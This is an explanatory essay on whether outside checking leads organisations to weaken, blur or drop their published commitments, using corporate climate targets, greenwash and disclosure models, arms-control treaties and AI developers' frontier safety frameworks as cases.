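# Does measuring organisations against their published commitments make them promise less?

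## What published commitments are and how their wording can change

A published commitment is a public statement by an organisation that it will or will not do something, in terms that others could check. Companies publish targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions. Developers of artificial intelligence publish policies on when they will hold back a dangerous model. Hospitals are held to standards of care written mostly by other bodies. Regulators, rating firms and campaign groups increasingly compare such statements with what the organisations do, in the hope that checking makes the promises more reliable. An organisation that expects to be checked may work harder to keep its promises, but it may also make promises that are easier to keep.

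Disclosure and verification are easy to confuse. A disclosure regime is a rule or rating scheme that makes organisations publish information about their conduct or plans. Verification is a check by someone other than the organisation on whether it kept its commitment. A company that adds up its own emissions and prints the total in its annual report has disclosed its emissions, but nobody has verified them. WBCSD is a business association that co-published the Corporate Standard, a widely used rulebook for counting company emissions. It listed the main greenhouse gas programmes of the mid-2000s, some of which required an outside verifier and at least one of which left verification optional.

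Whether a promise is worth checking depends on its stringency, meaning how much it demands compared with what the organisation would do anyway. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call much the same property of treaties "depth", which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they suggested using the situation at signing or a projection of the earlier trend as a crude substitute.

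How much a promise requires can depend heavily on whether it is measured against past emissions or against what emissions would be without any effort. For example, a paper company might have emitted 1,000,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019 and promised to emit half that by 2030. Measured against 2019, the promise requires a cut of 500,000 tonnes. If the company's emissions would fall to 800,000 tonnes anyway because its electricity supplier is closing its coal plants, the promise requires a cut of 300,000. If they would fall to 520,000 anyway, it requires only 20,000. The wording is the same in every case. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to deal with this in a voluntary programme for companies. Its *Guidance on Setting a GHG Reduction Goal* required a company's goal to be "aggressive" compared with the projected performance of its sector.

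### Five ways to rewrite a pledge

Suppose the paper company's pledge reads, in full, "We will cut emissions 50% by 2030," and its managers come to doubt that they will meet it. They could change the text in at least five ways.

| Change | What happens to the pledge | What an outsider can check in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | "We will cut emissions 30% by 2030." | The same quantity, against a lower bar |
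| Blurring | "We aim to be a leader in the low-carbon transition." | Nothing that could clearly count against the company |
| Dropping | The sentence is absent from the next annual report | Only an old copy, if someone kept one |
| Relocation | The 50% figure moves from a filing that a regulator polices to a page on the company's website | The same figure, with no penalty for missing it |
| Escape clause | "We will cut emissions 50% by 2030, provided our main competitors do the same." | The figure, followed by an argument about who the main competitors are |

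An author can weaken a commitment by lowering its number, narrowing its scope or attaching conditions to it. Strictly speaking, then, an escape clause is a form of weakening. It has its own row because it leaves the headline figure unchanged, so a reader who looks only for "50%" will see no change.

The scope of a pledge leaves the most room for quiet changes. The invented pledge does not specify several things that the glossary WBCSD published with the Corporate Standard covers, including whether the target is absolute (a fall in total emissions), the base year from which the company counts, and the boundary around the operations it includes. It also does not specify whether the company can count offsets, which are reductions elsewhere that compensate for its own emissions. If the paper company decides that it meant emissions per tonne of paper, and output grows by 40%, it can halve that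 ratio and still emit 700,000 tonnes. If it counts from 2012, when it emitted, say, 1,300,000 tonnes, half is 650,000. Either way it can report a 50% cut, although a reader in 2019 would have expected emissions to fall to 500,000 tonnes.

Some edits of this kind have legitimate reasons. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets criteria for corporate climate targets, requires a company to use the most recent year with comprehensive data as its base year whenever a new target cycle starts. It calls the update "a continuation, not a reset". A new base year alone is therefore weak evidence of retreat. A safer test is to convert the old and new versions into the same unit, here the tonnes of emissions each would allow in 2030, and compare them. This works fairly well for emissions, but policies on dangerous AI models have no common unit, which is one reason people can read the same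 two versions and disagree about which is stricter.

Dropping a commitment is the hardest change to detect, because there is no new text to read. It is also easy to over-interpret, since a company may delete its target and carry on with the plan behind it. Keeping quiet about one's environmental goals or results is called greenhushing. A company can also leave a pledge on its website for years and do nothing about it. The wording of a commitment, the organisation's actions and the reason the wording changed are separate facts, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

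### Changing the promise and gaming the measure

The paper company could also leave its pledge unchanged and lower its reported emissions without reducing pollution. It could sell its dirtiest mill to a buyer who runs it as before, or hand its most polluting process to a contractor whose emissions aren't counted. The reported total would fall while the pledge still read 50%. This is called gaming the measure. It leaves the promise demanding but makes the evidence that the company kept it misleading, whereas rewording can produce accurate evidence about an undemanding promise.

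Two well-known laws describe the gaming. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers start using it for control. A later and better-known version holds that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, attributes this version to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Campbell's law, after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, a police force judged on the share of recorded crimes it solves can raise that share by not recording the hard ones. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's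 law arguably came first, and that writers have applied Goodhart's so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

Both laws, at least in these forms, describe what happens to an indicator when the target is fixed. The police force in the example cannot announce that it now aims to solve fewer crimes. Neither law predicts what an organisation will do when it can change its own target.

### Who writes the text

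Only an author can reword a commitment, and the three settings where the evidence is best differ in who the author is.

Companies write their own climate targets. GHG Protocol (2026), which publishes the Corporate Standard, describes targets as optional under the current version, which offers guidance on setting them but does not require or recommend them. Companies also choose whether to seek SBTi's approval, though they must meet its criteria to get it.

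Governments, insurers and professional bodies choose most of the measures that hospitals report against, such as the English target for dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Hospitals can lobby over a measure, but they cannot rewrite it themselves shortly before the results are due.

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Its core is usually a conditional promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example. The capability threshold (the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards) is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model reaches this threshold,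 the developer may offer it only in ways that make a determined user reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model.

Developers test whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers the safeguards. Nobody can run the real experiment, because it would involve building weapons, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions on biology and chemistry. If a model does badly on tasks simpler than the dangerous one, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. Because the substitutes are rough, a developer can leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when results suggest that the model is near the threshold.

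An if-then promise requires little of the organisation that made it until a model approaches the threshold. The organisation can then adjust the threshold, the safeguards, or its judgement about whether test results show that the model has crossed the threshold. Adjusting either of the first two changes the promise. Adjusting the judgement can be a way of gaming the measure, which outsiders may find hard to distinguish from honest doubt.

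METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of these frameworks contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve contained provisions for updating the policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a pledge that also combined a firm promise with a right to revise. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, reproduces it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. They also stated that their approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they would publish their reasons. Revision clauses are reasonable in a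 young field, but they mean that an outsider who wants to hold a company to its framework has to specify which version.

Who writes a commitment also affects what a good record of compliance can prove. Downs and colleagues give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes there and in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with less time to practise will choose easier music, Haydn instead of Mahler, so she learns very little from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and tend to avoid ones they expect to break. The same argument applies to companies that write their own pledges. If nine in ten keep their promises, they may be diligent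 or they may have made easy promises, and the compliance rate cannot distinguish the two. Hospitals can game their results, but they don't set their own targets, so this doubt applies much less to them.

### Why a text changed

Suppose the paper company lowers its target to 30% in 2027, two years after an outside auditor began checking its progress. The audit may have caused the change. Other possible causes include a doubling in the price of electric boilers, a new government hostile to climate pledges, competitors abandoning their targets, and the company's engineers learning that the original plan could never have worked. To know whether the audit was responsible, we would need to know whether the company would have reworded the pledge at about the same time if nobody had been checking.

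An organisation's own account of why it changed a commitment is of limited help, because organisations tend to give several reasons at once. When the AI developer Anthropic (2026) revised its safety framework in February 2026, it cited capability thresholds that had proved more ambiguous than it expected, an anti-regulatory political climate, and higher-level safeguards that one company would struggle to put in place alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, reports a further justification, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. These reasons could all be sincere, and a reader would still not know which was decisive.

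The most useful evidence comes from comparing checked organisations with similar ones that nobody was checking. Costs, elections and competitors affect both groups, so if the checked organisations weaken their promises more, the checking is the likelier explanation. The comparison is most convincing when organisations are checked for reasons unrelated to their promises, for instance because a law applies only to firms above a certain size. Researchers can also look within a single document to see whether the organisation softened the clauses being checked but not others that were equally hard to keep.

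Other causes of rewording should produce different patterns. If politics is responsible, rewording should cluster by country and follow changes of government. If competitors are responsible, it should follow their moves, and the organisation should be willing to tighten its text again once they tighten theirs. If new knowledge is responsible, revisions should sometimes tighten the text and sometimes loosen it. It would be suspicious if an organisation revised a policy ten times and each time concluded that the old version was too strict, though this could happen in a field where early promises were guesses.

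These causes can also overlap. Managers may learn from an audit that the plan is failing, so that the check and the new knowledge are the same event. A company that expects an audit may also write 30% into the first version of its commitment. It then has no reason to reword it, and a researcher who counts edits will record a stable commitment. Detecting this would require comparing how strict first versions are between organisations that expected a check and those that did not.

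## The case that measurement makes organisations promise less

People who expect checking to weaken commitments argue that an organisation benefits from a promise when it publishes it, through goodwill from customers or a better rating. It faces a penalty only later, if it breaks the promise and someone proves it. A stricter check leaves the benefit about the same but raises the expected penalty, most of all for promises the organisation is likely to break. Promising less can therefore be the safest response, because it leaves fewer promises to break.

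Campaigners can strengthen this incentive. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, contrast two oil companies. BP advertised its efforts against global warming, and activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave it a mock award for greenwash. Exxon was among the loudest sceptics about climate change, yet it attracted less attention from activists. Lyon and Maxwell also cite Peloza's interviews with managers in charge of corporate social responsibility. Many worried that outsiders would see publicity about good works as self-serving, and many reported little or no self-promotion. Two companies and a set of interviews are thin evidence, but they suggest that critics sometimes punish companies more for falling short of their claims than for a poor record. Lyon and Maxwell built a formal model on that assumption.

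### How the threat of an audit can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about environmental or social performance while holding back the bad. Every statement in it may be true. The cruise company Royal Caribbean pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment, which it had installed on 3 of its 26 ships. Electric utilities in a voluntary programme of the US Department of Energy reported cuts in greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2003, while their actual emissions rose. The programme let a utility report on its successful projects and leave out its total emissions.

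Lyon and Maxwell's model has a company, its investors and an activist. Suppose the company owns two paper mills, each of which turns out either clean or dirty. Everyone knows the probability r that a mill is clean. For each mill, there is a probability θ that the manager learns the truth in time to report it. Investors know θ, but not whether the manager has learned the truth. The manager wants a high share price. He can withhold a result but cannot lie about one, because outsiders can verify whatever he publishes.

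The activist investigates when the company announces a success without giving the results for both mills. With probability α she proves that the manager was hiding a failure, and she then imposes a penalty P, perhaps by organising a boycott. She never punishes the company merely for having a dirty mill or for staying silent. Lyon and Maxwell assume this behaviour because it matches what they saw campaigners do, and do not derive it from the activist's goals.

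In most situations the activist makes no difference. A manager who knows only good news publishes it, and one who knows only bad news publishes nothing. She makes a difference when the manager knows that one mill is clean and the other is dirty. He can then report both mills, report only the clean one, or say nothing.

Suppose a clean mill adds 1 to the company's value, a dirty one adds nothing, r is 0.8 and θ is 0.5. If a manager with one of each reports both, investors value the company at 1. If he reports only the clean mill, they suspect he is hiding something but recognise that he may not know about the other mill, and Lyon and Maxwell's formulas give a value of 1.67. If he says nothing, the value is 1.33. Without an activist, he therefore greenwashes by reporting only the clean mill. Once the expected penalty (α times P) passes a third, he stays silent some of the time, and above about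 0.53 he always does. He never reports both mills, because investors value the company more highly when he says nothing.

Other companies respond to the same threat by becoming more open. The table compares the options of three companies when the expected penalty is 1 or more. All three greenwash when there is no penalty.

| Company | Chance a mill is clean (r) | Chance the manager knows (θ) | Value if silent | Value if it reports both | Response to a severe penalty |
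|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reputation, patchy information | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.27 | 1 | Silence |
| Good reputation, good information | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 1 | Full report |
| Poor reputation, patchy information | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 | Full report |

Investors already expect the first company to do well, so news of a success helps it little and admitting a failure hurts it a lot. The second company has the same reputation, but its manager nearly always knows the results, so investors take silence as concealment. Investors expect failures from the third company, so it gains from proving that it has at least one clean mill. Lyon and Maxwell call companies with r above 1/(2 − θ) "uninformed greens" and those with r below it "informed browns". The labels are loose, since the second company counts as brown only because its manager is so well informed.

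In the model, a stronger threat always reduces greenwash, but it can raise or lower the total amount of disclosure. Most of the evidence Lyon and Maxwell cite is about companies that disclosed more. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, for instance, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. Companies in environmentally sensitive industries were also more likely than others to respond to shareholder resolutions by disclosing their carbon footprints. The paper's support for the claim that well-regarded companies say less comes from the logic of the model and Peloza's interviews.

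Lyon later concluded that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely", according to University of Michigan News' *Brownwashing*, which covers a study of companies that understate their environmental achievements. The study found that growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval were more likely to exaggerate, so attention from some audiences encourages bigger claims. Princeton Alumni Weekly's profile of him, *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*, reports that he expected greenwash to decline and was surprised when it grew. The profile attributes this growth to a lack of clear accountability standards. If that is right, the expected penalty in the United States may never have become large enough to test the model's prediction that companies would stay silent.

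Companies in the model also have a reason to learn less about their own impacts. An environmental management system, which tracks those impacts, makes a company more likely to know them. The company then finds it harder to pass off silence as ignorance, so it has no incentive to install such a system. Lyon and Maxwell cite Delmas, who found that many US firms declined to adopt the international standard for these systems because they wanted to limit public access to internal information.

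### Why silence can last

An obvious objection is that investors should assume the worst about a company that says nothing, so every company except the worst would do better to speak. The next section takes up this argument, known as unravelling. Two older models from accounting give reasons why it can fail.

Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, sets out Robert Verrecchia's 1983 explanation of why managers withhold some news. Disclosure has a cost (it might help a competitor, for example), so a manager publishes only news that is good enough to outweigh it. Traders who hear nothing cannot tell whether the news is bad or merely not good enough to publish, so they do not assume the worst.

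A simplified version in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose companies' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and publishing costs 1. Companies worth more than 2 publish. The rest stay silent, and investors value them at 1, their average. A company worth exactly 2 ends up with 1 whether it publishes or not. If the cost rises to 3, the threshold rises to 6, and the silent share grows from 20% to 60%. Smith notes that the cost can include the expense of verifying the information. A rule that requires an expensive audit of every published figure could therefore silence a large middle group with nothing terrible to hide. Smith also records a common criticism that the model assumes the same cost for every company. With promises, the cost would probably be highest for the organisations most likely to fail.

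Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. One answer, as Smith explains it, is that managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones, even if few managers are uninformed. If values are again spread evenly from 0 to 10 and each manager has a one in ten chance of knowing nothing, informed managers stay silent when the value is below about 2.4, which is the case for nearly a quarter of them.

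Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether the firm has information. Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) describes how a manager can be caught withholding information. If investors discover bad news on their own, and the manager then publishes figures showing that things are less bad than they feared, he must already have had those figures.

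Both explanations apply to promises, though not equally well. A company without a climate target may have worked out that it could not meet one, or it may never have checked, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Deleting a target leaves much less doubt, because anyone with last year's report knows that the company had one. Dye's argument therefore works better for promises that organisations never make than for promises they withdraw. Verrecchia's applies to both, as long as readers can believe that the organisation is avoiding the expense of being checked rather than hiding a failure.

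### A model with a promise in it

These models are about reporting results, but a very simple model can represent the choice of a promise. A firm picks a target x between 0, which requires nothing, and 10. It gains x in reputation when it announces the target. Its chance of missing is (x/10)², so it misses a target of 5 one time in four and is certain to miss a target of 10. If it misses, it loses 10 if someone detects the miss, which happens with probability q.

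The firm's expected payoff is its reputation gain minus the expected penalty:

x − 10 × q × (x/10)² = x − qx²/10

As the target x rises, the gain grows at a rate of 1 and the expected penalty grows at a rate of qx/5. These rates are equal at x = 5/q, so the firm's best target is 5/q, or 10 if 5/q is greater than 10.

| Chance that a miss is detected (q) | Best target | Chance of missing it | Firm's expected payoff |
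|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 39% | 3.125 |
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 2.5 |

When q is 0.5, the firm announces a target it knows it will miss, because the announcement is worth 10 and the expected penalty is only 5. When detection is certain, it halves the target. Below 0.5, extra checking doesn't change the target, because the firm already promises the maximum. Doubling the penalty would have the same effect as doubling q, because only their product matters, as with α and P in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

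The model predicts that the firm will promise less, but gives no reason to think this is bad. A reader who relied on the target of 10 would always have been misled, while one who relies on the target of 5 will be right three times in four. The model also cannot show whether the firm does less once it promises less, because the chance of missing depends only on the target and not on the firm's effort. Finally, it assumes that the public gives full credit for any number the firm announces, however implausible, and changing that reward would change the result.

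### What a good compliance record can hide

In the model, the firm's compliance rate rises from zero to 75% as q goes from 0.5 to 1. A regulator who looked only at that rate would think that checking had transformed the firm, when the firm had only chosen an easier target. This is the orchestra problem from the previous section. Downs and colleagues raised it in answer to scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their agreements with little threat of punishment. These scholars concluded that enforcement matters less than helping states resolve disputes and build capacity.

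Downs and colleagues reply that most of these agreements required little. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required both sides to cut launchers and bombers, but allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40% and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, looks more demanding, but states made most of the emissions cuts before ratifying it. They describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious treaty in arms control, and it also had the most compliance problems. For example, the Japanese battleship Yamato was 95% heavier than announced.

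Downs and colleagues argue for more enforcement, and these cases do not show that more checking leads to easier promises. In their model, two states each start with tariffs of 100% and consider a treaty to reduce them. As the cuts get deeper, each state's temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37%. States therefore need stronger enforcement to sustain deeper treaties. Downs and colleagues cite the real example of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which lowered barriers further and made it much harder for an offending state to block retaliation.

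Their result differs from the one in the firm's model because treaties are reciprocal. A state accepts limits on its own tariffs in return for limits on its partner's, and it wants the partner's limits enforced. A company that publishes a climate target on its own gets no such commitment in return, so checking only makes its promise more burdensome. The argument that measurement reduces promises is therefore stronger for commitments an organisation makes alone than for bargains between several.

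### Why vague wording can beat an honest cut

So far the firm has responded to checking only by changing the number it promises. It can also change the chance that a missed target is detected. That chance depends on whether anyone checks and whether they can prove the miss. Auditors and regulators control whether anyone checks, but the firm largely controls whether a miss can be proved, because it words the promise.

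Suppose that someone checks half the time and the wording is clear, so that q is 0.5 and the firm promises 10. A law then requires an annual audit, so someone always checks. If the firm keeps its clear wording, q rises to 1, the best target falls to 5 and the firm's payoff drops from 5 to 2.5. But the firm could instead keep the target of 10 and loosen the wording until even a diligent auditor could prove only half of all misses. The paper company's pledge is loose in this way because it omits a base year and unit. With the looser wording, q returns to 0.5 and the payoff to 5, while the target stays the same.

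A firm can go further and write something that no evidence could contradict, which makes q zero. Readers may give such a statement less credit than a specific number. If a fully blurred version of the target of 10 earns a quarter of the usual reputation, the payoff is 2.5, the same as for the honest cut. If it earns more than a quarter, blurring is better for the firm. The exact fraction comes from invented numbers, but the choice depends on how heavily readers discount vague language. A reader skimming a sustainability report may hardly discount it. Vagueness also hides the retreat, whereas cutting a target from 10 to 5 is likely to attract press coverage.

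*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) notes that environmental reports are less standardised than financial reports and often leave the narrative to managers, who can choose wording that obscures unfavourable information. Omission may be the more common tactic, however. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, describe firms that respond to pressure to report by disclosing their relatively benign impacts. In a 2007 survey that Lyon and Maxwell cite, the marketing firm Terrachoice examined claims on 1,018 consumer products. Vagueness was one of its six categories of misleading claim, but by far the most common, at 57% of products, was advertising one green feature while ignoring larger problems. Product labels are different from corporate pledges, though, and a company with a single headline target has less to select from.

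The Washington Naval Treaty illustrates how much wording affects the detection of violations. It allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Two American carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, were closer to 36,000, and anyone with the true figures can calculate the excess. The treaty also restricted Japanese fortifications on certain islands, but it left "fortification" and "naval base" undefined. Downs and colleagues, who think most of the treaty's violations were deliberate, concede that ambiguity was a real problem there.

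### Where the retreat should appear

If measurement makes organisations promise less, we would expect them mainly to cut or weaken promises that are both hard to keep and easy to check. An organisation risks no penalty for a promise it would keep anyway, or for one that nobody could show it had broken. In an AI developer's safety framework, for instance, a promise to halt development after a specified test result would be much more likely to disappear than a promise to promote a culture of safety. The framework might even grow longer as its hard promises disappear, since the developer can add harmless language without risking a penalty.

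If this account is right, organisations should start promising less soon after failing a check begins to have serious consequences, for example when a regulator gains the power to fine or a rating firm starts to publish failures. They may start slightly earlier if they see the change coming. Mild scrutiny may have no effect for years, as in the firm's model when q is below 0.5, and an organisation might then cut back its promises quite suddenly. A slow decline that began long before anyone proposed a check would be hard to reconcile with this account.

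Lyon and Maxwell's model also predicts that organisations with good reputations and incomplete knowledge of their own performance will disclose less, while poorly regarded organisations will tend to disclose more. This differs from the usual suspicion that the worst performers have the most to hide. Few other explanations of why organisations retreat imply this pattern, so looking for it would be a demanding test of the model.

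If organisations abandon their hardest promises first, measurement may not be the reason, because a recession or a change of technology would have the same effect. A better test is to compare easily checked promises with ones that are about as hard to keep but harder to check. If organisations soften both kinds at the same rate, something other than measurement is probably responsible. Such pairs are hard to find, because the promises organisations state in precise, checkable terms are often the ones they already expect to keep.

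## The case that measurement makes commitments hold

People who think checking strengthens commitments are more confident that readers will ask why an organisation blurred or deleted a promise. If readers assume the worst, retreating hurts the organisation about as much as failing would, so it may do better to keep the promise and work harder at it. On this view, the promises most at risk are the ones nobody checks, because an organisation can drop them without being asked to explain.

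### Why silence should give a firm away

The theory behind this view comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Both papers are about what a seller will reveal if he cannot lie but can say as little as he likes.

Suppose ten firms have qualities from 1 to 10. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the range of qualities and pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

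If all ten firms stay silent, buyers pay the average, 5.5. The best firm publishes because it can then get 10. The average of the remaining nine falls to 5, which gives the next firm more reason to publish, and so on. In the table, firms publish sooner than this, because every firm above the average gains by publishing straight away.

| Firms still silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | Firms that gain by publishing |
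|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

At the end only the worst firm has nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers can identify it by its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. The rounds don't have to take place in real time, because buyers can work through them in their heads. Grossman shows that the argument holds even for a monopolist that buyers have no experience of and will never deal with again.

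The argument also covers vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that could hold up to 100 apples and says it contains at least six. A rational buyer concludes it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Such a reader would take the paper company's claim to be a leader in the low-carbon transition to mean the smallest cut that fits the words, which may be no cut. In the previous section's example, blurring a target beat an honest cut if readers gave the vague version more than a quarter of the usual credit, but Grossman's readers would give it almost none.

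Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. If a company tracks twenty environmental indicators and publishes five, such a reader assumes the other fifteen are no better than the weakest of the five.

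### Which assumptions fail

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the basic result. Sellers must know their own quality, be able to disclose it for free and not compete strategically with one another. Quality must have a single, well-defined dimension. Buyers must all want the same thing, value every improvement, know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Milgrom concedes that his version takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

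Salad dressing is hard for the theory to explain, because measuring and printing fat content is cheap. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Mathios of the American market. Before a labelling law took effect, many makers of higher-fat dressings left the fat content off the label, and fat content varied widely among the unlabelled products. The fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales once the law required disclosure, so buyers had evidently not assumed that unlabelled dressings had the most fat.

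The cost of disclosure also explains little in the case of health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer. Only about half of them voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national committee. Some did the work of reporting to the committee and then told it not to publish their results under their names. Jin, who studied them, thinks the decision whether to disclose had more to do with standing apart from competitors. In later work with Sorensen, she found that insurers that allowed publication were better on average, but their quality overlapped with that of insurers that didn't, so withholding results was a weak sign of poor quality.

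A laboratory experiment suggests that disclosure can fail because of its audience. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders decided whether to reveal private information to receivers. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, and senders predicted this accurately on average. A watchdog that reported every year what silent companies had been hiding might provide that feedback, though results from a laboratory game may not carry over to sustainability reports.

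The check also has to involve real verification. Dranove and Jin cite Edelman's finding that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe issuing its seals without checking sites closely.

### Promises as warranties

A further difficulty is that nobody can verify a promise on the day an organisation makes it. Grossman argues that if a product's quality is too costly to prove, the seller can offer a warranty against something the buyer will be able to observe, such as a breakdown.

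Suppose a machine is worth 100 to a buyer if it works and 40 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays 60 after a breakdown, so the buyer ends up with 100 either way and will pay up to 100 without knowing how reliable the machine is. At that price, a seller whose machines break down one time in ten keeps 94 on average, and a seller whose machines break down half the time keeps 70. If they instead charged 85 with a warranty of only 20, the reliable seller's average would fall to 83 and the unreliable seller's would rise to 75. A buyer who is offered the weaker warranty can therefore tell that the seller is the unreliable one, and should refuse.

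A penalty for missing a target resembles a warranty, and a company that adds an escape clause or asks for a lighter penalty invites suspicion, as a seller does by limiting a warranty. The comparison is imperfect because most published commitments don't require the company to compensate people who relied on them, and an escape clause may protect a company against events outside its control. But it explains why supporters of this view want verification. If nobody can observe the breakdown, a warranty is worthless, so reliable sellers gain nothing by offering one.

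Checking can also supply some of the conditions for unravelling. An auditor lets a company prove its results, and blank cells in a rating table draw attention to what companies haven't disclosed. Dropping a promise should be especially damaging once someone publishes the old and new versions side by side. But this may also discourage companies from making promises. Dranove and Jin mention work by Grubb on sellers who score well now but fear having to keep disclosing if their scores fall.

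### When effort is cheaper than retreat

In the previous section's model, a firm gained x in reputation by announcing a target of x and missed it with probability (x/10)². The firm could respond to checking only by changing the target or its wording, but in practice a firm can also try harder to meet the target.

Suppose the firm can spend money to halve its chance of a miss. It then misses a target of 10 half the time, and a target of 5 one time in eight. If detection is certain and a miss still costs 10, its expected payoff before paying for the effort is:

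x − 10 × ½ × (x/10)² = x − x²/20

The reputation gain still grows at a rate of 1, but the expected penalty now grows at a rate of only x/10. The two rates are equal at x = 10, so the best target rises back from 5 to 10. The payoff rises from 2.5 to 5, so the firm makes the effort and keeps its original target if the effort costs less than 2.5. If it costs more, the firm cuts the target to 5 as before.

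| Chance that a miss is detected | Best target without effort (payoff) | Best target with effort (payoff before its cost) | Most the firm would pay for the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 (8) | 10 (9) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 (5) | 10 (7.5) | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 (3.125) | 10 (6) | 2.875 |
| 1 | 5 (2.5) | 10 (5) | 2.5 |

The main point in favour of this view is that effort is worth nothing to the firm without any checking. But the value of effort stops rising well before detection becomes certain. In this model, a check that catches every miss motivates no more effort than one that catches half of them, because a firm under strict checking can promise less instead. The exact figures depend on the invented formula, but the firm can promise less whatever formula is used.

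The firm that tries harder also ends up with the worse compliance record. It misses its target of 10 half the time, while a firm that cut its target to 5 misses only a quarter of the time. A regulator who rewarded compliance rates would therefore favour the firm that cut its target. The firm that tries harder can also still gain from vague wording. If it makes its target vague enough to bring detection back down to 0.5, its payoff before the cost of effort rises from 5 to 7.5, unless readers are sceptical enough to give a vague target less credit.

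### A promise as an internal forcing function

The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In a real company, one team may want a safeguard while another wants to launch the product, and a published commitment can settle the dispute in favour of the safeguard. Anthropic makes this argument in its February 2026 account of its safety framework, where it describes the framework as "an internal forcing function". The company hoped the framework would speed up work on important safeguards by compelling it to treat them as requirements for training and launching new models.

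Its main example is ASL-3, a tier of safeguards in the framework for more capable models. The ASL-3 rules for deployment mainly concern people with modest resources and expertise who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Such a person might try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own standard. These screen what users send and what the model produces, and block dangerous content. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and reports that their cost to the company was reasonable.

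This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its policy worked, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without publishing a framework. Anthropic also notes that some other developers have built similar classifiers for biological weapons. It presents this as a sign of the framework's influence, but it could equally mean that those developers would have built them anyway. The account is some evidence that publishing a commitment can raise effort, but weaker evidence that outside measurement does, because the pressure it describes came from the written policy and the staff who took it seriously.

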